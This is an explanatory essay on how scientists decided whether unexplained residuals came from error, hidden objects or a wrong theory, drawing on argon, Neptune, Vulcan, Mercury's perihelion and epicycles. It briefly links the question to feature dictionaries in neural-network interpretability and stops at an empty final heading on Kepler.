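# How sciences decided whether unexplained residuals were noise or a wrong ontology, and when to abandon feature dictionaries for neural networks

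## What is a residual, and what can it mean?

A residual is the difference between an observation and what a theory or model predicted. If a table of planetary positions puts Mars at one point in the sky and a telescope shows it slightly to the west, that gap is a residual. Almost every theory that makes numerical predictions leaves some, including the best theories, so the existence of a residual means little by itself. The hard part is finding its cause. Some residuals came from a faulty instrument, some from a planet nobody had seen, and a few from a theory that was wrong about what kinds of things exist. Scientists usually had to judge the cause, and decide where to spend their effort, long before the answer was clear.

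Most residuals disappear once someone repeats the measurement or corrects a slip. An anomaly is a residual that survives the usual checks for error and that the theory does not explain. A theory's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that exist if the theory is right. For a nineteenth-century chemist, these were elements with fixed weights that combine with one another. A framework consists of an ontology and the core laws that scientists hold fixed while they adjust everything else. Auxiliary assumptions are the other premises that a prediction needs. To predict where Uranus will be tonight, an astronomer uses the law of gravity, but also the masses of the other planets, a complete list of those planets, and some optics to interpret what the telescope shows.

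A residual can then mean four things:

1. Error or chance. The measurement was off, or random scatter happened to fall that way.
2. A wrong number or auxiliary assumption. The calculated speed of sound stayed below the measured one until Laplace allowed for the heat that compression produces in air.
3. A missing object of a familiar kind. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus strayed from its predicted path.
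4. Wrong laws or wrong kinds of things. Mercury strayed too, and there the remedy was a new theory of gravity.

The list runs roughly from a misread dial, which leaves the theory intact, to a wrong framework, which means rebuilding every result that rests on it. Scientists tend to try the explanations in this order, which is sensible, but the fact that an explanation requires little change to the theory is weak evidence that it is true. The categories also overlap. A badly calibrated balance, for example, involves both measurement error and a false auxiliary assumption.

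### The method of residues

The astronomer John Herschel gave the classic account of how to learn from a residual in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (dated to 1830 in Pence's *Herschel's Methodology in the Scientific Community*). A scientist estimates the effects of all known causes as exactly as possible, subtracts them, and treats whatever remains as a new phenomenon to explain. Herschel thought the science of his day advanced mainly in this way.

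Herschel's first example was Encke's comet. The gravity of the sun and planets explained nearly all of its motion, but it returned slightly earlier than predicted each time. Herschel reported the accepted explanation, that drag from a thin medium spread through space was shrinking the orbit and so shortening each circuit. He thought this reasonable because there were other grounds for believing in the medium. The residual was real and astronomers had calculated it correctly, but they were wrong about its cause. They now attribute it to the recoil from gas escaping the comet.

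John Stuart Mill later turned the procedure into a formal rule. Suppose that the circumstances A, B and C come before the effects a, b and c. If earlier work has shown that A produces a and that B produces b, then one may subtract those and assign c to C. For quantities this is

residual = observed total − (effect of A + effect of B).

Mill recognized that the rule works only if C is the sole remaining candidate, and that nobody can be quite certain of this. He therefore held that the evidence is incomplete until someone obtains C separately and tests its effect, or derives that effect from known laws. The formula also assumes that the effects add up. This is true of the weights of gases in a globe, but it is an empirical assumption that could be false in other cases.

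### Why logic does not pick the reading

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, explained why a residual arrives without a label. Nobody can derive a prediction P from a single hypothesis H. The derivation also uses auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on, up to Aₙ:

if H and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ, then P.

When P fails, at least one of H, A₁, … Aₙ is false, but we can't tell which from that failure alone. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, traces the first statement of this argument to 1894 and calls it truly novel for its time.

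Duhem's own example came from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam should form alternating dark and light bands where it met its reflection from a glass plate. He looked for the bands, did not find them, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition by assuming that brightness measures potential energy instead.

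Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer where the problem is from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem still thought some responses to a residual were more reasonable than others. Suppose a precise apparatus shows a falling weight accelerating slightly unevenly. Physicists could rewrite mechanics, or they could blame air resistance. Duhem agreed that they are right to blame the air, because this preserves a large and successful theory and because similar corrections have worked so often before. But physicists can keep explaining residuals this way for too long. For centuries, the principle that light travels in straight lines was as secure as any in physics. When Grimaldi observed light bending around obstacles, physicists attributed the effect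 to some source of error, and optics advanced once they stopped doing so.

Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense" to decide whether to patch a theory or rebuild it. He admitted that good sense is vague, and both sides of a dispute will claim to have it, but he thought it wins in the end. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one hypothesis after another. Logic did not force him to give it up, but he did so when Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air.

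Duhem's argument is strongest against a single experiment, but scientists seldom stop at one. If they can test the auxiliary assumptions separately, they can narrow down what might be wrong. Each of these tests relies on auxiliary assumptions of its own, but they are different ones. Someone who defends an assumption against the results of many such tests eventually has to suppose that many unrelated assumptions all failed in the same direction.

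In practice, scientists also start from a default assumption. The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, argues that astronomers who compared Newtonian calculations with the sky mostly took the law of gravity for granted and asked what further forces were at work. Any source they proposed had to have detectable effects besides the discrepancy that prompted it. Smith's claim concerns gravity research only, but chemists in the 1890s handled a residual in much the same way.

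### Rayleigh's nitrogen

In 1892, chemists believed that removing the oxygen, carbon dioxide, water vapour and trace of ammonia from air left only nitrogen. In *Density of Nitrogen*, a letter to *Nature* that year, the physicist Lord Rayleigh described two ways of preparing it. In one, hot copper took up the oxygen. In the other, he bubbled the air through liquid ammonia and heated the mixture, so that the oxygen combined with the ammonia's hydrogen. If the chemists were right, both methods should have produced the same gas, but the gas made with ammonia was lighter by about one part in a thousand. Rayleigh asked the readers of *Nature* for suggestions.

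Rayleigh at first regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience", as he recalled three years later, but then he set out to enlarge it. In *Argon*, a public lecture of 1895, he said that one should "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation". About a seventh of the lighter gas had come from the ammonia and the rest from the air. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the gap grew about fivefold. The shares alone would suggest a factor nearer seven, but the starting figure was only approximate. The residual had changed with a known variable, the proportion of nitrogen that came from the air.

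He then prepared the gas in other ways and weighed each product in the same globe, under standard conditions.

| Source of the nitrogen | Weight in the globe (g) |
|---|---|
| Air, oxygen removed by hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, oxygen removed by hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, oxygen removed by ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
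| Urea | 2.2985 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |

The three atmospheric samples average 2.3102 g and the five chemical samples average 2.2990 g, a difference of about 11 milligrams, or 0.5%.

Chance could not produce this difference in weight. The econometrician Aris Spanos, in *The Discovery of Argon*, reanalysed twenty single weighings that Rayleigh had published in 1894, ten of atmospheric nitrogen and ten of chemical nitrogen. The lightest atmospheric sample weighed 2.30956 g and the heaviest chemical one 2.30182 g, so the two groups do not overlap. The gap between their averages is about 23 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such a gap. A fault in a single preparation would not easily explain the table either, since eight preparations fall into two groups according to where the nitrogen came from.

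Rayleigh next checked an auxiliary assumption, that the samples were pure. Leftover oxygen would have made the atmospheric gas too heavy. But to explain even the small gap of 1892, oxygen would have had to make up about one per cent of the sample, and Rayleigh could detect none with a reagent that absorbs it. Hydrogen would have made the chemical gas too light. To test whether the apparatus removed hydrogen, he added one or two parts per thousand of it to nitrogen made by the copper method, ran the mixture through, and weighed the result. The density did not change, so the copper oxide in the apparatus was removing the hydrogen.

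A subtler possibility was that the chemical nitrogen was pure but some of its two-atom molecules had split into single atoms. Several correspondents suggested this, and Rayleigh leaned towards it at first. Single atoms ought to pair up again in time, so he kept a supply of the light gas for eight months, refilled the globe under the same conditions, and found the same weight. Passing a silent electric discharge through both kinds of gas changed neither.

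The remaining explanation was a heavier ingredient in the air. Rayleigh and his collaborator, the chemist William Ramsay, acknowledged the obvious drawback that a gas all around them would have gone unnoticed. Henry Cavendish had come close to discovering it in 1785. He had used electric sparks to make atmospheric nitrogen combine with oxygen, absorbed the products, and found a small bubble, about 1/120 of the nitrogen, that would not react. Rayleigh repeated the sparking on a larger scale with better equipment, while Ramsay removed the nitrogen by passing it over red-hot magnesium. Both were left with an unreactive gas, about one per cent of the starting volume, which they named argon.

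They had now done what Mill asked for and obtained the suspected cause by itself. A gas in an electric discharge emits light at characteristic wavelengths, and the lines of argon, which William Crookes mapped, matched those of no known substance. Rayleigh thought the spectrum alone would be enough to prove the gas new. He also compared the spectra of the samples from the two methods side by side and could see no difference.

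Rayleigh and Ramsay had several reasons to think the extraction had not created the argon. Chemical nitrogen, put through the same treatment, yielded only a small fraction as much. Rayleigh traced that fraction to the water used in handling the gases, because argon dissolves in water about two and a half times as readily as nitrogen. He could test this explanation because it implied that air dissolved in water should be unusually rich in argon. He boiled the gases out of water and found about double the usual proportion. In another experiment, which used neither sparks nor magnesium, he drew air through porous clay tobacco pipes, from which lighter gases leak faster. The nitrogen he prepared from the remaining air was heavier than ordinary atmospheric nitrogen.

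The amounts also matched. Spanos reports that Ramsay later used the densities and atomic weights to calculate how large the original gap should have been. He got 0.01186 g, compared with 0.01117 g in the improved measurements.

Argon was therefore a missing object, but it is less clear whether it was one of a familiar kind. Ramsay's measurement of its specific heats suggested a gas of single atoms. Combined with a density about 20 times that of hydrogen, this implied an atomic weight near 40, where the periodic table had no vacancy. Argon also did not combine with anything the two men tried at first. *From Discrepancy to Discovery*, a study of how argon became an element, stresses that chemists had treated reactivity as part of what made something an element.

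Dmitri Mendeleev, who had devised the periodic table, and James Dewar tried to keep it as it was by arguing that argon was nitrogen in three-atom molecules. That gas would have a density of 21, and Ramsay could not get a figure as high as 20. Ordinary nitrogen mixed into his sample could have explained the difference only if it made up about 14 per cent, and a spectroscope could easily detect 2 per cent. Rayleigh still would not claim certainty in 1895. The dispute faded as Ramsay isolated helium, neon, krypton and xenon, which joined argon in a new column of the table, and by 1903 Mendeleev had conceded. Chemists kept their elements and most of their laws, but gave up the assumption that every element combines with others.

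Unlike many scientists, Rayleigh could make nitrogen with and without the suspected ingredient, and he eventually isolated that ingredient. Researchers who study neural networks now have a different kind of residual to explain. A feature dictionary approximates a network's internal activity as the sum of a few learned parts, but the sum does not quite match the original. The mismatch may be noise or parts missing from the dictionary, but it may also mean that the network is not built from such parts.

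## Why did a hidden planet explain Uranus but not Mercury?

Astronomers have several times explained a planet's deviation from its predicted orbit by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This reasoning led them from Uranus's motion to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, but it also led them to explain Mercury's motion with Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. In the twentieth century they searched for a "Planet X" beyond Neptune for the same reason, until they found that the outer planets had not deviated after all. The inference was reasonable each time, so the different outcomes must be due to details of the evidence.

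### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel, John's father, discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times, from 1690 onwards, and taken it for a star, so there was soon a century of positions. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, could not make one orbit fit both the old and the new observations, even after he allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observations and left them out, but within a few years Uranus had departed from his tables as well. By the mid-1840s, according to Smith, the gap had reached 120 arcseconds, about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than that, so astronomers could see the pattern only after they had subtracted those effects.

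Astronomers tried several explanations. A comet might have struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single blow would not keep changing the orbit for decades. Neither a resisting medium nor a massive moon fitted the long run of data. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, thought gravity might behave differently so far from the Sun, according to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel had suggested that gravity might vary from one body to another. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, note that experiments went against this idea and that astronomers had dropped it by the 1840s. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris never seriously doubted Newton's law, and looked for a planet.

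Astronomers normally calculate how a known planet affects another. Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams in Cambridge had to work backwards from the effect to the planet. They did not know its mass, its distance, the shape and orientation of its orbit, or its position along that orbit. They did not know the true orbit of Uranus either, because Bouvard had fitted the orbit he calculated to positions that the unseen planet had already disturbed.

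The residuals alone could not determine the planet's mass and orbit, mainly because a heavy planet far away can pull about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Adams and Le Verrier therefore both started by assuming a distance. They took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it, which gives planetary distances as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun (AU). The rule worked for Uranus with n = 6, and n = 7 gives 38.8 AU, roughly twice as far out.

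In *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus*, Adams grouped the modern observations into 21 equations. Each set the observed error at a given date equal to the effect of small corrections to Uranus's orbit plus the pull of the unknown planet. He added the older observations, except the doubtful one of 1690, and solved for the unknowns by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared leftover errors. The error for 1840 had been 67 arcseconds. With the new planet included, no error between the 1770s and 1840 exceeded 2.4 arcseconds.

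Adams's predictions of Uranus's position were less accurate for the years after 1840, which he had not used in the fit. By 1845 the error had grown to 12.4 arcseconds if he assumed the unseen planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, and to 10.2 if he assumed it was about 3% closer than that. He correctly inferred that the real planet was closer still.

Le Verrier was the one who published his prediction before the discovery and persuaded someone to look. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on it. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and the object was at 326°57′, just under a degree away. Unlike a star, it showed a small disc, and by the next night it had moved.

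The predicted orbit was much less accurate than the position. The masses below are from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019), and the other figures are from Krajnović.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
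| Mass (Earths) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, concluded that Neptune was not the planet of the calculations and that Galle had found it by a "happy accident". The timing did involve some luck, because Uranus overtook Neptune around 1821, in the middle of the period with good observations. Neptune pulled Uranus forward as Uranus approached and held it back after it had passed, so the residuals contained a good deal of information about Neptune's direction but much less about its distance. The predicted orbits were long ellipses that happened to come in to 32 or 33 AU at about the right time, and the excess mass partly made up for the excess distance. By the figures in the table, Le Verrier's mass was 2.1 times too large, but mass divided by distance squared, which governs the pull, was only about 1.5 times too large.

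Peirce later changed his mind. He calculated Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton and found that a planet of that mass, in Neptune's actual orbit, did account for the motion of Uranus, including the 1690 observation that had fitted worst. Neptune also disturbed Saturn slightly, an effect Adams had told astronomers to look for. Astronomers therefore had much more evidence that Neptune was the cause than its discovery near the predicted place.

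### Mercury and its repairs

Mercury's anomaly was smaller than Uranus's and of a different kind. It concerned the planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. Newton's law would keep this point fixed if Mercury and the Sun were alone, but the other planets make it move slowly around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) puts the total advance, as seen from the Earth, at about 5,600 arcseconds a century. It attributes about 5,026 of these to the wobble of the Earth's axis, 278 to Venus, 154 to Jupiter, 90 to the Earth and about 10 to the remaining planets. This leaves about 43 arcseconds unexplained, less than one per cent of the observed advance.

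Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859 from the times when Mercury crossed the face of the Sun, and estimated it at 38 arcseconds a century. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb added six more crossings and got 43. By 1895 he had compared the theory of the inner planets with 62,000 observations, and the discrepancy was 29 times its probable error.

Le Verrier proposed matter inside Mercury's orbit, though he doubted at first that anyone could have missed a whole planet there. Then an amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Lazutkina (2017), in *Theoretical terms and theoretical objects of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artefacts*, notes that Le Verrier accepted the sighting but admitted that such an object was too light to account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The object did not reappear when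 predicted. According to Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (2016), observers announced a dozen or more sightings over two decades, but nobody replicated any of them. The last serious claim came from James Watson, a respected asteroid hunter, at the eclipse of 1878, and he may have mistaken a star for a planet. *Hypothetical Planets* reports that photographs of the 1929 eclipse showed no new object brighter than ninth magnitude near the Sun.

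Astronomers also had less to guide them than in 1846. An inner planet of mass m at distance a advances Mercury's perihelion by an amount proportional to ma². A body of three Earth masses that circled the Sun every three days would produce the observed advance, but so would one with a quarter of the mass at twice the distance. The residuals of Uranus had risen and fallen over decades, which revealed the direction of Neptune. Mercury's perihelion advanced at a steady rate, so astronomers could not use it to work out where along its orbit Vulcan would be.

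If the unseen matter pulling on Mercury were spread out, that would explain why nobody could find it. Le Verrier was willing to settle for a belt of small bodies, and another candidate was the dust that reflects sunlight to produce the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky after dusk and before dawn. But matter heavy enough to turn Mercury's orbit would also pull on the other planets. Newcomb examined the more plausible proposals in 1895 and rejected them all. Smith reports that many of them failed because they conflicted with the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars.

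If the Sun bulged at its equator, its pull would depart slightly from the inverse-square law and Mercury's perihelion would advance. But a bulge large enough to account for the unexplained advance would be visible, and measurements of the Sun's disc had already ruled out one that large.

**A different exponent.** In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance not as 1/r² but as 1/r^(2+δ), with δ about 0.00000016. Newton had shown that in a nearly circular orbit under such a force the angle from one perihelion to the next is

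360°/√(1 − δ) ≈ 360° × (1 + δ/2).

The extra angle is about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

The Moon's motion ruled out Hall's law. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the δ Hall needed for Mercury would advance the near point of the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds more per century. In 1903 Ernest Brown, who was completing a new theory of the Moon's motion, showed that δ could be at most about a quarter of what Hall needed. The orbits of the other three planets did not rule the law out at the time, though Berche and Medina repeat the common claim that they did. Hall's corrections for those planets fell within Newcomb's uncertainties, and Newcomb built the same corrections into his official tables as a stopgap.

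### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. To a very good approximation, the theory adds a small term to Newton's equation for the orbit, and the perihelion then advances in each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit) and e the eccentricity. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million km and e is 0.2056, so 1 − e² is 0.958. This gives

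27.84 km / 55.5 million km ≈ 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians,

or 0.1036 arcseconds per orbit. Over 415 orbits the total is 43.0 arcseconds a century.

Hall had chosen δ to fit Mercury's motion, whereas every quantity in Einstein's formula was already known from other work, so nothing in it could be adjusted. The formula also avoids the difficulty with the Moon. Hall's correction is the same fraction of a turn for every orbit, while Einstein's depends on the mass of the central body and shrinks as the orbit widens. For the Moon's orbit around the Earth, Einstein's correction is about 0.06 arcseconds a century.

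Smith gives the figures for all four inner planets, in arcseconds a century.

| Planet | Unexplained (Newcomb, 1895) | Hall's exponent | Einstein's theory | Unexplained (later measurements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

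Someone who had only the 1895 column would have preferred Hall's law to Einstein's, because Einstein's figure for Mars was too low to match it. Einstein replied that the observations had established the advance only for Mercury. He left the rest to the astronomers, whose later measurements agreed with him.

### Planet X

After the discovery of Neptune, the orbit of Uranus still seemed to show small discrepancies. Percival Lowell attributed them to another planet, Planet X, of about seven Earth masses. He died in 1916 without finding it. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, working at the observatory Lowell had founded in Arizona, found a moving object close to where Lowell had expected the planet, and astronomers at first took it for Planet X.

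The object was Pluto, which was far too small to cause the effect. A planet of the predicted size should have appeared as a disc, but Pluto appeared as a point and was about six times fainter than predicted. Batygin and colleagues trace how estimates of its mass fell from seven Earth masses to one in 1931, and then to about 0.002 after the discovery of its moon Charon in 1978. Pluto was in roughly the right place by coincidence. Neptune had also been close to its predicted place, but it had enough mass to cause the effect.

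Some astronomers therefore kept looking for the real Planet X. Their case depended on Neptune's mass, because an error in that mass produces a false residual in the calculated motion of Uranus. Estimates of the mass had never agreed well. In *The Mass of Neptune and the Orbit of Uranus*, Seidelmann, Duncombe and Klepczynski (1969) concluded that the Sun is 19,349 times as massive as Neptune, whereas earlier analyses had given 19,314 and 19,094. Voyager 2's flyby in 1989 showed that Neptune was 0.5% less massive than astronomers had assumed.

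In 1993 Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory recalculated the orbit of Uranus with the new mass, refitted it to the observations, and found that the anomaly disappeared. *Hopes Fade in Hunt for Planet X* (Croswell, 1993) reports that most of the odd positions from 1895 to 1905 came from a single telescope, while two other instruments recorded nothing unusual in those years. Neptune had also seemed to stray, but it had not completed an orbit since its discovery, so astronomers did not know its path well enough to tell whether it had. Robert Harrington, who had long searched for Planet X but never put the odds of its existence above 50%, agreed that the new mass reduced some of the main residuals but denied that they disappeared entirely.

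### Residuals as evidence for Newton

Smith argues that explaining residuals by proposing unseen matter severely tested Newton's law, even though astronomers could always propose another planet when one strayed, and dust if they failed to find that planet. In Smith's view, two centuries of residuals provided better evidence for the law than simple agreement with observation would have.

The argument depends on how the residuals arose. Astronomers calculated the orbit that would result if Newton's law were exact and only the known bodies were acting. When observations departed from that orbit in a clear pattern, they looked for a source with other checkable effects, included all those effects in the next calculation, and were left with a smaller residual. Each new residual was detectable only because the law and all the earlier corrections were very nearly right. If the law had been merely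 a curve fitted to the data, the residuals should at some point have stopped having identifiable causes.

Smith's best example is the Moon. Brown's theory, finished in 1919, contained over 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one that Brown added only to fit the observations. Without that term, the Moon strayed from its predicted position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a wave lasting about 225 years. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth, whose rotation served as the astronomers' clock, was turning unevenly. Uneven rotation would make every body seem to run fast or slow together, in proportion to its speed. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury and the Sun had the same wave, scaled to their speeds, and atomic clocks later confirmed that the Earth's rotation varies. He could match the waves only because hundreds of Newtonian corrections for four bodies were accurate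 enough not to obscure them.

Even Mercury's 43 arcseconds depended on Newton's theory, because they are what remains after subtracting the roughly 532 arcseconds that Newton's theory predicts from the pull of the other planets. Einstein could use the figure because he had required his own theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and nearly constant. Astronomers could therefore keep Neptune and all the other sources they had identified when the theory changed.

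This is a persuasive account of why astronomers were right to rely on Newton's law for so long. But, as Smith accepts, it supports the law only as a very close approximation within the solar system, which is less than Newtonians believed they had. All the evidence came from places where gravity is weak, and it could not have excluded a theory like Einstein's that nobody had yet thought of. Under this method, a residual also counts against the law only after the search for its source has failed, and astronomers had no agreed point at which to declare failure.

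### What astronomers could know before 1915

Looking for Vulcan was sensible in 1860 because the same reasoning had just found Neptune, and proposals to change the law of gravity had a poor record. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut added a term to the law because the near point of the Moon's orbit seemed to move twice as fast as Newton's theory predicted, but he then found that he had left out part of the calculation. Bessel's proposal to explain Uranus's motion by changing the law had also failed.

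By about 1905, observers had searched for Vulcan for more than forty years, Newcomb had rejected the various distributions of matter, and Brown had excluded the simplest change to the law. Smith concludes that no physically workable explanation was left within Newton's theory. An astronomer could reasonably have suspected the law by then, but would have had trouble saying how strongly. Newcomb's 1895 study had listed three other discrepancies in the inner planets, each two or three times its probable error. One of them, in the motion of Venus's nodes (the points where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit), led the physicist Harold Jeffreys to question general relativity, which could not explain it. The discrepancy vanished when Raynor Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Mercury's anomaly was much larger relative to its error, so there was good reason to take it more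 seriously, but its size did not show what kind of cause it had.

The anomaly didn't suggest a replacement for Newton's law either. Einstein began from a conflict between Newton's gravity and his own special theory of relativity, and used Mercury to check his results. In 1913, an earlier version of his new theory of gravity had given only 18 arcseconds. Lahav and Massimi, who compare the choice with the one cosmologists now face over dark matter, doubt that astronomers could have used any rule to decide in advance whether to add an object or change the law. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point, that no single disagreement with theory "waves a flag" to mark itself as the important one.

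Newcomb spent much of his career on two small residuals, in the motions of Mercury and the Moon, and had explained neither when he died in 1909. Mercury's required a new theory of gravity, while the Moon's came from the Earth's uneven rotation.

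## Could epicycles have absorbed any error at all?

A hidden planet can explain only some residuals, because it also pulls on its neighbours and astronomers can look for it. Until the early seventeenth century, astronomers described planetary motion by combining circles, and an extra circle had no other effects that they could check. People now use "adding epicycles" to mean saving a bad theory with one small repair after another. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, but the astronomers who used them added very few, and the number of epicycles was not why astronomers gave up the system.

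### Ptolemy's circles

Planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but each one periodically moves backwards for some weeks or months. Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, reproduced this retrograde motion with two circles for each planet. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a large circle, the deferent, with the Earth inside it. The planet appears to reverse when it is on the inner part of the epicycle, because there it moves backwards faster than the deferent carries it forwards.

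The planets also move faster through some parts of the sky than others. To reproduce this, Ptolemy made the deferent an eccentric, a circle centred away from the Earth. He also introduced the equant, a point as far from the centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre turns through equal angles in equal times as seen from the equant.

The Alfonsine Tables, from which European astronomers of around 1500 calculated planetary positions, used one epicycle, an eccentric and an equant for each outer planet, and nearly all the numbers were Ptolemy's own. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, found this by recomputing the tables to check a popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to correct errors, until Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543 and made the system simpler. He cites an encyclopaedia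 article that gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century, and a common claim that Copernicus cut the total from 80 circles to 34. Gingerich then calculated daily positions for three centuries, and these agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stöffler, the most successful almanac-maker of his day. Stöffler would presumably have used a better scheme with more epicycles if one had existed. Astronomers also had little basis for devising one, since Gingerich found almost no recorded observations from before 1450.

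The figure of 34 comes from an early sketch by Copernicus. For the planets' motions in longitude, along their usual track through the sky, Gingerich counts 15 circles in Ptolemy's system and 18 in Copernicus's mature one. Copernicus disliked the equant because it meant a planet never really moved at a uniform speed, as a passage on the website Intellectual Mathematics shows. But without the equant he needed more epicycles, according to Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*.

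Copernicus's system was not much more accurate either. For almost four decades, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared his observations with predictions from both systems. According to figures in *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, published in Inference, Copernicus's system was usually more accurate for Jupiter and Saturn, and Ptolemy's for Venus and the Sun. On 10 August 1593, Ptolemy's system put Mars 5.3° ahead of its observed position, and Copernicus's put it 4.1° behind.

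Copernicus knew that the Alfonsine Tables were inaccurate. Gingerich's *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* describes a note in Copernicus's copy that records Mars as more than two degrees ahead of the tables and Saturn as one and a half degrees behind. These differences match the tables' errors in early 1504. Copernicus never gave the errors as a reason for proposing that the Earth moves, and Gingerich thinks he understood that new numbers in the old Earth-centered system would correct them.

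### Why circles can fit almost anything

A complex number x + iy can represent the position of a point in a plane. A point that moves steadily around a circle has the position c·exp(iωt), where t is the time, ω is the speed of rotation, and c is a complex number that sets the radius and the starting direction. If the centre of that circle moves around another circle, the two positions add. A planet on n linked circles is therefore at

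z(t) = c₁exp(iω₁t) + c₂exp(iω₂t) + … + cₙexp(iωₙt).

The offset of an eccentric is simply a term with ω = 0.

When the circles' speeds are all whole-number multiples of one speed, their sum is a Fourier series. In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson used a standard theorem about such series to show that a finite number of epicycles can approximate any path that repeats, has no breaks and has a finite length. However small the chosen margin of error, enough epicycles will keep the planet within it at every moment. Hanson also drew a planet that moves in a square. With finitely many circles the sides stay slightly wavy, but the waves can be made smaller than the width of the drawn line.

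A good fit with epicycles is therefore poor evidence that planets move on real circles, because circles could fit a square orbit just as well. (Feature dictionaries raise a similar concern, since some with random directions also fit well.) But each epicycle adds three numbers to estimate, namely its radius, speed and starting position. The theorem also guarantees a fit only to a path that is already known, not to the planet's future path.

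### How few circles Mars needed

Mars moves very nearly in an ellipse with an eccentricity e of about 0.093. Put the Sun at zero, take Mars's average distance as 1, and let M be an angle that starts from zero at perihelion and grows steadily by 360° per orbit. If we ignore terms in e³ and higher, the orbit is

z = −3e/2 + (1 − e²/2)exp(iM) + (e/2)exp(2iM) + (3e²/8)exp(3iM) + (e²/8)exp(−iM).

| Term | Size for Mars | Role |
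|---|---|---|
| −3e/2 | 0.140 | Offset of the centre from the Sun |
| (1 − e²/2)exp(iM) | 0.996 | Main circle |
| (e/2)exp(2iM) | 0.047 | Epicycle |
| (3e²/8)exp(3iM) | 0.0032 (11 arcminutes) | Left over |
| (e²/8)exp(−iM) | 0.0011 (4 arcminutes) | Left over |

The first three terms describe an off-centre circle with one epicycle. Copernicus's model of a planet's orbit has the same form, as University of Texas' *Model of Copernicus* sets out, with the centre 3e/2 from the Sun and an epicycle of radius e/2. It lacks the last two terms. Their effects on Mars's direction from the Sun partly cancel, and leave an error of

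(3e²/8 − e²/8) sin 2M = (e²/4) sin 2M,

which never exceeds 7.4 arcminutes. Ptolemy's equant leaves an error of the same maximum size.

When the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, Mars is so close that this error can appear nearly four times larger from the Earth. It is still less than half a degree, so circles can't explain most of the error of four or five degrees in August 1593. The rest came mainly from inaccurate numbers and from a reference point slightly away from the Sun, which Johannes Kepler later corrected.

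### Kepler's eight arcminutes

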